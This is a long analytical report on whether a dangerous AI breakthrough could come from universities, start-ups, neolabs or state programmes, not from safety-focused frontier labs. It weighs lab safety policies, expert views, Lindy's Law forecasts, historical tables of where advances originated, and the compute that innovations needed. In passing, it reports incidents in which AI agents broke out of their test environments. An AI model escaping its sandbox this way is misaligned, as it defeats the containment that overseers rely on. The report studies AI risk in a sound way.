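# Could a dangerous AI breakthrough come from outside the safety-focused frontier labs?

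## The worry, its terms and the argument behind it

A frontier lab is a company whose best artificial intelligence (AI) models are the most capable of the day or close to it. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have published policies on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do with the results. In this report, a safety-focused lab is a frontier lab with such a policy, regardless of how well it follows it.

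Some people who work on AI risk think that regulators and campaigners who watch only the biggest labs may be watching too few developers. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT may eventually be replaced, and the idea that replaces them could come from a university group, a small company or a state programme with no safety policy. Ideas also spread more easily than hardware. A graduate student can read a paper in an afternoon, whereas a large data centre takes a year or more to build and costs billions of dollars.

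Some sceptics expect LLMs to reach dangerous capability before any other kind of AI does. Others expect the big labs to absorb any new idea before its inventors can do much with it. A third objection comes from the best-known advocate of a new approach, who does not believe that AI threatens humanity.

### Algorithms, compute and training

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to carry out. The algorithms that matter most in AI are the ones by which a system learns, which are distinct from the system they produce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how systems learn in deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading systems. The developer starts with a network of simple processing units in layers, in which each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The developer feeds the network examples,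 and whenever the network makes a mistake, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold patterns that no programmer wrote down. This process is called training, and the trained model is in practice a very large file of weights.

A developer needs a method, data and chips, and ends up with weights. Algorithmic insight means knowledge of a better method, as distinct from data, chips or weights. Compute means computing power, measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that. Developers finish in weeks or months by using tens or hundreds of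 thousands of chips at once. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Better training methods and more compute can substitute for each other up to a point. If a new training procedure achieves with 10^25 FLOP what used to take 10^26, it has a compute-equivalent gain of ten, meaning that a developer who adopts it gets about the same result as one who keeps the old procedure and uses ten times the compute.

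Most leading systems share a basic recipe, known as the current paradigm. They use a network design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, using an immense body of writing from across the internet. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly on selected examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Newer systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more compute per query. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing part of recent improvement has come from post-training and this extra compute. People still regard all this as one recipe, though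 it has changed a good deal since 2017.

### What a safety policy commits a lab to

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies.

The typical policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR compared, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The lab tests its models against the threshold before release, and often during training, and tries to draw out everything the model can do to avoid underestimating the danger. If a model comes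 close, the lab has to protect the weights against theft and add safeguards against misuse, and it has to stop if the safeguards are not good enough.

The policies vary in how firmly they commit a lab to stop. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine include a commitment to hold back release, and eight include a commitment to halt development. Halting development matters most for a lab that has just found something new, because a model can be dangerous inside the company before it is released. At its highest threshold, "Critical", OpenAI's policy explicitly requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

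The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of which came out after the comparison, so the counts above describe late 2025. Law has also begun to require such policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but that requirement doesn't cover a small team with a clever method.

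### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the worry runs like this.

1. A better recipe than today's is still to be found.
2. An outside developer could find it.
3. That developer, or others like it, could reach dangerous capability with it before more careful labs catch up.
4. That developer would take less care than a safety-focused lab.

Therefore a breakthrough made outside is more dangerous than the same breakthrough made inside.

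A breakthrough is a new method that makes possible what existing methods could not do at any scale that even the best-funded developer could afford. If the definition used a smaller budget, any saving could count as a breakthrough for a developer with little enough money. A tenfold saving on training does not qualify, since a lab with ten times the budget could have trained the same model the old way. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not qualify either, because the stronger model already has the ability.

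"Outside" covers every developer other than the safety-focused frontier labs, including academics, start-ups, labs with little compute and state programmes. The term does not imply that these developers take less care, which would need separate evidence. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, are not frontier labs, but both appear on METR's list of published safety policies.

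The conclusion compares two cases, and the comparison depends on the claims about speed and care. The claims that a better recipe exists and that an outsider could find it determine how often the comparison will matter. Suppose someone gives even odds that a better recipe turns up in the next decade, even odds that an outsider finds it if it does, and even odds that the outsider then reaches dangerous capability first. The chance of all three is one in eight. The second and third odds have to assume that the earlier events happened, because the claims are linked. A recipe that needs very little compute is easier for a poorly funded team both to discover and to build out, so anyone who expects such recipes should raise both.

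The phrase "or others like it" covers cases where the discoverer isn't the one who does the damage. For example, a university group could publish a method that a less scrupulous company then uses to train a model at scale.

The four premises leave out speed, which counts against the conclusion. A frontier lab that makes a breakthrough already has the chips to exploit it, perhaps within weeks. An outsider with the same idea may have to raise money and rent hardware first, and that delay gives everyone else time to notice. The conclusion follows only if the frontier labs' greater care reduces the danger by more than their greater speed adds to it.

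Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts every part of the worry. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects a new kind of algorithm that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also expects a new recipe and is trying to build one, but he rejects the danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the prospect of AI wiping out humanity does not worry him "at all". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, thinks today's recipe may be enough, in which case an outsider would have little of importance to find. The blogger Scott Alexander takes the risk from AI seriously but expects any frontier lab willing to bet on a new recipe to scale it up quickly.

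### One breakthrough, three dates

People who argue about where a breakthrough came from often have different moments in mind. They may mean when someone first works out the method, when someone first shows that it works (usually on a small problem), or when someone first uses a lot of compute to build a large system with it. A different developer can be responsible for each step.

The large system usually matters most when assessing danger, since small demonstrations are seldom dangerous themselves. The exception is Byrnes's scenario, in which a dangerous system needs so little compute that the demonstration and the large system are nearly the same event. The demonstration is the best marker of origin, because before it a field has hundreds of untested ideas and no good reason to back any one of them. A breakthrough therefore counts as outside if an outside developer makes the first demonstration,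 and the builder of the first large system needs a separate entry.

The transformer is a hard case for any such rule. Google researchers came up with the idea and demonstrated it on translation in a 2017 paper, but OpenAI, then a young non-profit, was the first to scale it up as a general text generator. Amodei, who worked there at the time, described the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei*. GPT-1 learned from a fairly small collection of literary text, fan fiction as he remembers it, and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. For GPT-2, the team gathered text from across the internet by following links on Reddit. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression that nobody had trained it to do.

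The definition above makes this breakthrough hard to date. In 2017 the transformer looked like a better way to translate, and a careful observer might well have seen it as part of a run of steady gains. The abilities that the older recipe could not match appeared only after another company added data and scale. Calling Google "inside" is also awkward, because no lab had a safety policy until 2023. Still, Google found the method and another company was the first to build the important system with it, even though Google was much richer.

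The second hard case is the neolab, a start-up that pursues long-term research with large private funding. Neolabs have been founded since about 2023, usually by researchers from leading labs. LeCun's own company shows why they are a hard case. Smith (2025) reported that less than a month after LeCun announced he would leave Meta, he was in talks to raise money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. The company had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

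LeCun had worked on the approach for years at Meta, whose published policy promises to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk. If AMI Labs makes the first convincing demonstration, the breakthrough will still count as coming from outside. That seems right, since Meta's policy does not bind its former employees. But the case shows that an outsider need not be poor or unconnected. AMI Labs' billion dollars is more than the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of developing a leading system from scratch. A neolab can have the people and money of a frontier lab and lack only the policy. We would need evidence about neolabs to know whether lacking one makes them behave worse.

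### Is there a better recipe to find?

LeCun argues that LLMs manipulate language without a model of the world it describes. In his lecture at Brown, he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can plan by trying out actions in it before acting. Companies now sell LLM "agents" that take actions, but LeCun thinks almost none of these agents can predict the results. His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026), an LLM learns mainly to predict the next words in a sequence, while JEPA builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to model what goes on behind the words. LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are not a viable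 path to human-like intelligence.

He does not think the replacement is close. According to Brown University, the most he would predict was that within five years researchers might be convinced they are on a good path. He is also unalarmed because he blames bad engineering for the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, which he told Forlini were "totally preventable." This is less reassuring about outsiders than it sounds, because safety would then depend on how competent their engineers are.

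Others agree with LeCun on the technical point. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander, the psychologist Gary Marcus answered "Probably so". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a start-up, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. LeCun and Sutton are both raising or spending money on the claim that LLMs fall short, which is a reason for some caution about their views, although Amodei's company has staked far more money on the opposite claim.

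The strongest evidence that a better recipe exists comes from the human brain, Byrnes's example, rather than from any start-up. On his account, the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank, and people have used it to invent farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists do not know how it works, so at least one powerful learning method exists that nobody has yet written down. One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found it already. Byrnes grants that sudden, overdue breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but answers that they do happen. He notes that suitcases went a long time without wheels, and that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

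Amodei concedes part of this. Pre-training uses trillions of words, far more than any human sees, which he called "a genuine puzzle". He suspects that this does not matter, because a brain starts with structure that evolution built over a very long time, while a language model starts from random weights. He would therefore place pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He thinks a few ingredients matter, chiefly the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a goal that keeps working at scale, and that clever new methods matter little. He says that reinforcement learning now improves with scale as pre-training did, and that the existing paradigm "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He put the chance of that within ten years at 90%.

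The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Byrnes is right that the brain shows there is something to find, and Amodei could still be right that nobody will need it. If LLMs reach dangerous capability first, someone may still find a better recipe, but the large labs will already have brought the danger about, and the recipe's origin will matter less. So far, events have fit Amodei's view better on this point. In February 2026, Byrnes told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he no longer says LLMs will "plateau", and that he would have to admit some surprise at how powerful they have become. He still thinks they have shortcomings that will never go away.

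It is harder to say when a new paradigm might come, and the best-known estimate uses very little information. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argued against people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across the board, is safely distant because it needs a new paradigm. He applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the rule to social commentary by the journalist Albert Goldman some sixty years ago. The transformer is nine years old, so the middle estimate for the next advance of equal size is nine more years, and Alexander put the chance of one within about three years at 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his middle estimate was sixteen years,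 with a 25% chance of one within about five.

Alexander gave no formula, but his numbers fit a standard version of the rule. If the last advance came T years ago, the chance of another within the next s years is s / (T + s). With T = 9, the chance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years. An estimate this wide rules out little, but it serves his purpose of showing that "we need a new paradigm" and "AGI is far off" are different claims.

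The rule's main weakness is that its forecast depends on which past advance you count from. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises two questions about the rule in general, how to define the thing being timed and how often to update the forecast, and both matter here. The last landmark on Alexander's own list is the 2024 models that reason in steps. Counting from those models puts the 25% point eight months away, while counting from the multi-layer neural network, which he dates to 1967, puts it about twenty years away. Updating causes a separate problem, because a period without an advance lengthens the forecast but never counts against the rule. If nothing has happened by 2029, for example, T will be 12 and the 25% point will have moved out to four years. The rule also ignores everything known about the field. Alexander adds some of that knowledge back by treating the Lindy figure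 as an upper limit on the wait, since the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems may soon help with the research. However, the next big advance might be only one of several that AGI requires.

He also argues that while LLMs keep improving with scale, frontier labs don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one, and that if scaling stalls, they will try the proposals they already have. He means this as a reason to expect little delay, but it also implies that while scaling keeps working, much of the search for a new paradigm will happen outside those labs. Amodei's account is different. He told Patel that Anthropic is working on models that learn on the job and has a good chance of solving the problem within a year or two.

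Finally, the Lindy clock starts from a date that could only be chosen in hindsight. In 2017 few people outside the field had heard of the transformer, and its larger consequences took years to appear. An equally important idea may already be in print. If so, the first of its three dates has passed, and we are waiting for a demonstration that makes people notice it.

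## Where past breakthroughs came from

Outsiders have found important methods before, which supports the second premise, that an outside developer could find the next one. How often this happens depends on what one counts. Universities write most AI papers, and companies build nearly all of the leading models. Counting the methods used in those models gives an answer somewhere in between.

### Thirteen advances

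The table lists thirteen advances that shaped today's systems, dated by first public demonstration. The last column gives the kind of institution behind each advance at the time. DeepMind, for example, was an independent London start-up when it published deep Q-learning in December 2013, and Google bought it the following month.

| Advance | What it did | Year | Where | Kind of institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
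| ImageNet network | Recognised objects in photographs far better than older methods | 2012 | University of Toronto | University |
| Deep Q-learning | Learned Atari games from the screen and the score | 2013 | DeepMind, London | Start-up |
| Neural attention | Let a translation model look back at the relevant words of the original | 2014 | University of Montreal | University |
| Diffusion models | Generated data by learning to remove noise step by step | 2015 | Stanford and Berkeley | Universities |
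| Residual networks | Used shortcuts between layers to make very deep networks trainable | 2015 | Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing | Large company |
| Transformer | Built a translation network around attention | 2017 | Google | Large company |
| Learning from human preferences | Trained a system on people's choices between pairs of its attempts | 2017 | OpenAI, with DeepMind | Non-profit lab, with a Google subsidiary |
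| Scaling laws | Predicted how a language model improves with size, data and compute | 2020 | OpenAI | Well-funded AI company |
| Rotary position embedding | Gave a transformer a better way to represent word order | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | Small company |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Got a model to write out intermediate steps by showing it examples | 2022 | Google | Large company |
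| FlashAttention | Computed attention faster, with the same results | 2022 | Stanford | University |
| Latent attention | Shrank what a model must hold in memory as it writes | 2024 | DeepSeek, Hangzhou | Small company backed by a hedge fund |
| Reasoning models | Learned through reinforcement learning to work at length before answering | 2024 | OpenAI | Well-funded AI company |

Universities produced four of the thirteen breakthroughs, small companies three, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI the other six. Five came from organisations that are now safety-focused frontier labs, or six if DeepMind's work as a start-up counts. I have left out recent candidates such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving system published in 2025, because it is too early to tell whether they matter.

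Of the five advances up to 2015, three came from universities, one from a start-up and one from Microsoft. Google and OpenAI produced all three advances between 2017 and 2020. Of the five since then, two came from Google and OpenAI, and one each from Stanford, Zhuiyi and DeepSeek. A table that went further back would include more universities.

The recent mixture is less encouraging for outsiders than it looks, because the three outside entries since 2021 are refinements and don't meet the definition of a breakthrough. FlashAttention does the same calculation with less waiting for memory, and latent attention saves memory but adds a little complexity. A lab with enough chips could have done without either. Rotary position embedding improved the transformer without giving it a new kind of ability. The scaling laws don't meet the definition either, because they help a developer decide how to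 use compute but add no ability.

That leaves four plausible breakthroughs in language models since 2017: the transformer, learning from human preferences, chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models. Google or OpenAI demonstrated each of them first. In image generation, however, university researchers founded a new paradigm, diffusion, at a time when companies already dominated work on language. The 2015 paper set out the method, a Berkeley team showed in 2020 that it could produce high-quality images, and it became the standard way to build image generators.

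### Papers, records and models

Thirteen hand-picked rows are weak evidence, and reclassifying one of them changes a share by eight percentage points. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sorted hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their authors all worked at universities, all worked in industry, or came from both.

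Universities published most of the papers, but industry papers drew more attention. Among papers published in 2015, those by all-industry teams were 74% more likely than those by all-academic teams to rank in the top tenth for citations over the next five years. Mixed teams did best on the raw figures, though their lead shrank once the researchers adjusted for field, seniority and the larger size of mixed teams. Collaboration did little to combine the two styles of research. Papers whose first and last authors, who usually lead the work, both came from industry tended to be more cited and more conventional than papers led by academics in both positions.

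Liang and colleagues measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times the median for industry teams, and academic teams still scored higher after controls for field, team size and seniority. This is weak evidence that universities will find the next paradigm. The measure rewards papers that join distant fields, which is at best a loose proxy for the kind of novelty the second premise requires. One high-scoring paper applied Bayesian neural networks to chest X-rays. By contrast, the researchers' example of a highly cited paper was the one that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights that became one of the most widely used in the field.

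They also examined 173 notable models in language and vision. Universities produced most of the record-setting ones around 2012. In 2022, industry teams produced 25 and academic teams two. The list included only models with at least 1,000 citations and use in large projects, which favours organisations that can afford to build big systems. A record-setting model can also be based on someone else's idea, so this count is better evidence of who builds the first large system than of who first demonstrates an idea.

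Newer figures continue both trends. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the list is not complete. The company category is also much broader than the safety-focused labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 38 of the 95 models (19, 12 and 7), and Alibaba alone made 11.

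Published research, by contrast, has shifted toward academia. Academic institutions produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and industry produced 11%. Industry had 19 of the year's 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) credits 4,851 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), Google is at or near the top in the early years from 2019, but by 2024 Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology lead.

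Universities may have caught up in language model research now that they can download capable models to work on. Companies may also have stopped sharing what they know. The figures fit either explanation, and both are probably true.

### The methods inside large models

Counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as an important one. A better test is whether the builders of large models used an idea. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) lists innovations drawn from a survey of LLMs and traces each to the paper that first introduced it. It then checks for each innovation in the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023, which included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA.

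The final list had 26 innovations. Google, counted separately from DeepMind, originated 14, which were used 55 times across the ten models. OpenAI originated five, which were used 19 times, and Meta originated three, which were used 13 times. Innovations from all three companies averaged about four models each, so Google led because it originated more of them.

The study compares companies with each other, so it cannot show how often outsiders innovate. Cottier and colleagues left out every innovation whose authors all worked at universities, including the Adam optimizer. They also warn that their choices of innovations and models are somewhat arbitrary. For example, OpenAI and Meta swap places in the ranking if "prompting for in-context learning" (putting examples of a task in the prompt for the model to learn from) does not count as an innovation.

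Barnett (2025) included academic work in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Both were state-of-the-art open models at release and came with detailed accounts of their training. Barnett attributes seven of the innovations to universities and 29 to industry.

The industry figure looks less lopsided when broken down by his country labels. Nine of the 29 industry innovations came from companies for which he lists no American connection: five from DeepSeek, one from Zhuiyi, and one each from firms in Britain, Canada and Singapore. The other twenty came from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but OpenAI produced only one. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 share only five innovations, three of which came from outside the large American companies. These are byte-pair encoding, which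 divides text into fragments, from Edinburgh; AdamW, a refinement of Adam, from Freiburg; and rotary position embedding, from Zhuiyi. The other two are Google's transformer and ZeRO, Microsoft's technique for splitting a model's training across many chips.

Most of these methods brought only small gains, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the gains from individual innovations in language-model training. Among those whose benefit does not depend on scale, most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5, and only a handful approached or passed a factor of two. The study describes progress as long stretches of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. Barnett's 36 methods are mostly refinements, so his count is better evidence of who improves the existing approach than of who replaces it.

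### Do the labs with the most compute find the most?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compared the labs with the most compute with "compute-poor" rivals that have about a tenth as much. It concluded that many of the most notable innovations came from the compute-rich labs, and gave modern transformer-based LLMs, scaling laws and reasoning models as examples, all from Google or OpenAI. The evidence supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that most of them did.

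The essay gives several reasons to expect this pattern. Researchers need compute to test whether an idea still works at scale, and labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Some methods help more when a developer uses more compute, so rich labs have more reason to look for them. Rich labs can also outbid others for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China.

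Epoch AI also sets out a counterargument, that labs short of compute have more reason to gamble on a method that might save a great deal of it. DeepSeek's latent attention is an example of what a shortage of compute can lead to. A lab planning an enormous training run has more to lose if an untested method fails, so it may keep to methods it knows work. Scott Alexander similarly expects frontier labs to avoid risky new paradigms as long as scaling keeps producing gains.

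The table supports the cautious form of the judgement. It includes all of Epoch AI's examples, and compute-rich organisations account for six of its thirteen advances. Among plausible breakthroughs demonstrated since 2017, they account for four of five, if diffusion is dated by the Berkeley images of 2020.

Compute may not fully explain this pattern. Epoch AI grants that developers may not have needed much compute to come up with these innovations, though it still finds it significant that compute-rich labs were the ones that did. If talent and concentration mattered most, a neolab that hires the same people could make such breakthroughs too, and it would count as an outsider.

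The other reason is that some of today's rich labs were small when they made their discoveries. OpenAI was about eighteen months old when it published its work on human preferences. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAI quickly matched the training compute of DeepMind, the previous leader, helped by a 2019 partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic started in 2021, and Cottier and colleagues estimated that by mid-2023 its Claude 2 had taken the third-largest training run on record. A list that sorts past discoveries by the discoverers' present wealth will always overstate the role of wealth, because the rich labs became rich partly through their success.

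### How the record is skewed

All of these lists start from ideas that succeeded, so they can show what share of successful ideas came from universities but not how likely any particular university project is to produce one. If we divide Barnett's 29 industry innovations by the 1,425 industry papers on foundation models, and his seven academic ones by the 4,851 academic papers, an industry paper looks about fourteen times as likely to contain an innovation that a leading open model uses. The comparison is crude because the innovation and paper counts cover different years and topics. The second premise depends on the share, however, and outsiders are so numerous that they can produce a good part of the successful ideas even if each has a low success rate.

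Lists of past successes also leave out good ideas that nobody with enough money tried at scale. Some of those ideas must have come from universities, which are the least able to run large experiments. Any of them may be a breakthrough that has not yet been demonstrated.

Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues. Barnett notes that DeepSeek originated five of the seventeen innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks his table therefore overstates the Chinese share. Without those five, universities have seven of the remaining 31, or 23%. Liang and colleagues found that industry teams preferred to cite other industry teams, and called the result an "industry bubble". *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports the same pattern in papers that large technology companies funded, although the difference is only about 2%. Tracing ideas through citations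 will therefore miss some of the academic work that industry methods build on.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has clearly fallen since. They suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products as AI became more profitable, and that the remaining industry papers may essentially be academic research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers*, the industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by about a seventh.

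*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds some evidence that the leading companies published less research in 2024 than in 2023. Google DeepMind's output fell most steeply, and the paper raises the possibility that the company is holding work back for competitive reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little to begin with. Each has fewer than 65 papers on AI in general, against 969 for Google DeepMind, when credit for a paper is divided among its authors.

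Barnett's choice of models has the same weakness. He could study only open models, because developers of closed ones don't publish how they trained them, so he may have missed years of discoveries at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is the main reason to distrust the recent rows of the table, where outsiders seem to recover. A university that finds a faster way to compute attention publishes it, while a frontier lab may use it without telling anyone. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it announced what the model could do but didn't disclose most of the method.

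Credit is also hard to assign even when everything is public, as Cottier and colleagues found with pre-normalisation, a change to where a transformer rescales its internal numbers. The earliest use they found in a transformer was in a paper by two Facebook researchers. An Nvidia team later found one version of it crucial for stable training, but cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT instead of the Facebook paper. The GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on image recognition from Microsoft. Cottier and colleagues chose to credit the Facebook paper, but four companies have some claim to the idea.

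People usually credit whoever made an idea work at scale. Cottier and colleagues trace the use of transformers for continuing text to a 2018 Google paper on generating Wikipedia articles, though most people would name OpenAI's GPT. Epoch AI reasonably lists the transformer-based LLM among the discoveries made by groups with a lot of compute, but the attention mechanism it relies on came from a university three years before the transformer. Databases add errors of their own. OpenAlex, the catalogue of papers that Cottier and colleagues used, credited the Toronto ImageNet network to OpenAI because a journal reprinted the paper in 2017, when one of its authors worked there. The original paper listed no industry affiliation. Cottier and colleagues noticed the error and removed the entry by hand.

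Correcting for these biases would probably make the shift from universities to companies look steeper than it does in the raw counts. Self-citation and misplaced credit understate the importance of outsiders, mostly in the older part of the record, while secrecy understates the importance of frontier labs, mostly in the last four years.

### A base rate for each kind of source

Two of the lists are detailed enough to give a share for each kind of source.

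| Kind of source | The thirteen advances | Barnett's 36 innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 4 (31%) | 7 (19%) |
| Smaller companies | 3 (23%) | 9 (25%) |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | 6 (46%) | 20 (56%) |
| State programmes | 0 | No separate category |

Outsiders have made one in five of the plausible breakthroughs since 2017. They appear to have found around half of all the important methods, but that share overstates their chance of a breakthrough because many of those methods are refinements and the labs' own recent discoveries are partly hidden. I estimate that the best-funded labs have about a 60% chance of being the first to demonstrate the next breakthrough, universities about 20%, smaller companies and neolabs about 15%, and state programmes about 5%. These figures are judgements, and I would accept a total for outsiders anywhere between a quarter and a half.

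The figure for smaller companies is the least certain because neolabs have hardly any record yet. Their nearest equivalents, DeepMind in 2013 and OpenAI in 2017, both made important discoveries within a few years of starting. But these are the start-ups people remember. Nobody has listed the AI start-ups from the same years that discovered nothing, and that list would surely be much longer.

None of the thirteen advances came from a state programme, but if they were a random sample, the true share could still be as high as about 20%. Governments also do AI research. Stanford HAI attributes 12% of AI publications in 2024 to government institutions, and 25% in China. A secret programme would not appear in any of these counts.

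The odds should also depend on the kind of breakthrough. For a large advance that builds on LLMs, as reasoning models did, I would raise the chance that it comes from the best-funded labs to about 75%, since they have made every such advance so far. If the breakthrough replaces LLMs, which is the main worry here, I would put the chance of an outside discovery at about even. The last time the field changed its basic approach, around 2012, a university made the decisive demonstration, and researchers at universities and a start-up produced most of the advances of the next three years. That precedent is only partly relevant, because large companies were spending far less on AI then.

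## How much computing power it takes to find a new idea

The chance that an outsider makes the next breakthrough depends partly on how much computing power it takes to find one. Thousands of groups can compete if testing a new method takes a few chips, but most universities and small companies cannot if it takes a data centre. Two studies of language-model training have results that seem to conflict. One found that about half of a long list of useful discoveries needed very little compute. The other found that most of the benefit came from two changes whose value grows with the amount of compute used.

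### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated the compute used to develop each of the 36 innovations he had traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including ablations, which are test runs with one component removed to see what it contributes. Where a paper was unclear, he sometimes got the figures from its authors.

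Barnett recorded both the total number of operations and the combined speed of the chips, because a project can need a lot of one and little of the other. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. They may still need many chips for a short time. Microsoft's ZeRO, for example, used hardly any operations, but the researchers tested it on hardware about as fast as fifty H100s, the Nvidia chip Barnett uses as his yardstick.

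Discovering the transformer took little computing power. Barnett puts all the training in the 2017 paper at 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Google's researchers used one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, a chip from 2016, which together could do about 85 trillion operations a second. At that speed the training takes five and a half days. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips rarely run at their peak, but at half that speed a student with one rented H100 could repeat every experiment in the paper in about 22 hours. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than two million times as much compute as all of those experiments together.

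The table converts some of Barnett's other totals into time on a single H100. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Meta's multi-token prediction method trains a model to predict several fragments of text at once.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on one H100 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours |
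| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 27 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 4.9 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 12 years |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods a group could have developed with limited compute. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. He concludes that limits on compute would not by themselves slow the search for better methods very much.

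The eight-chip figure probably overstates what small groups can do. Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the innovations, and 14 of those fit on eight H100s. But nine of the eleven innovations that used the most operations have no hardware figure, and their developers presumably had plenty of chips. If all thirteen missing cases needed more than eight, the share that fit on eight falls to 39%. However, a group with too few chips can sometimes run them for longer, so a project that used twenty may not have needed that many.

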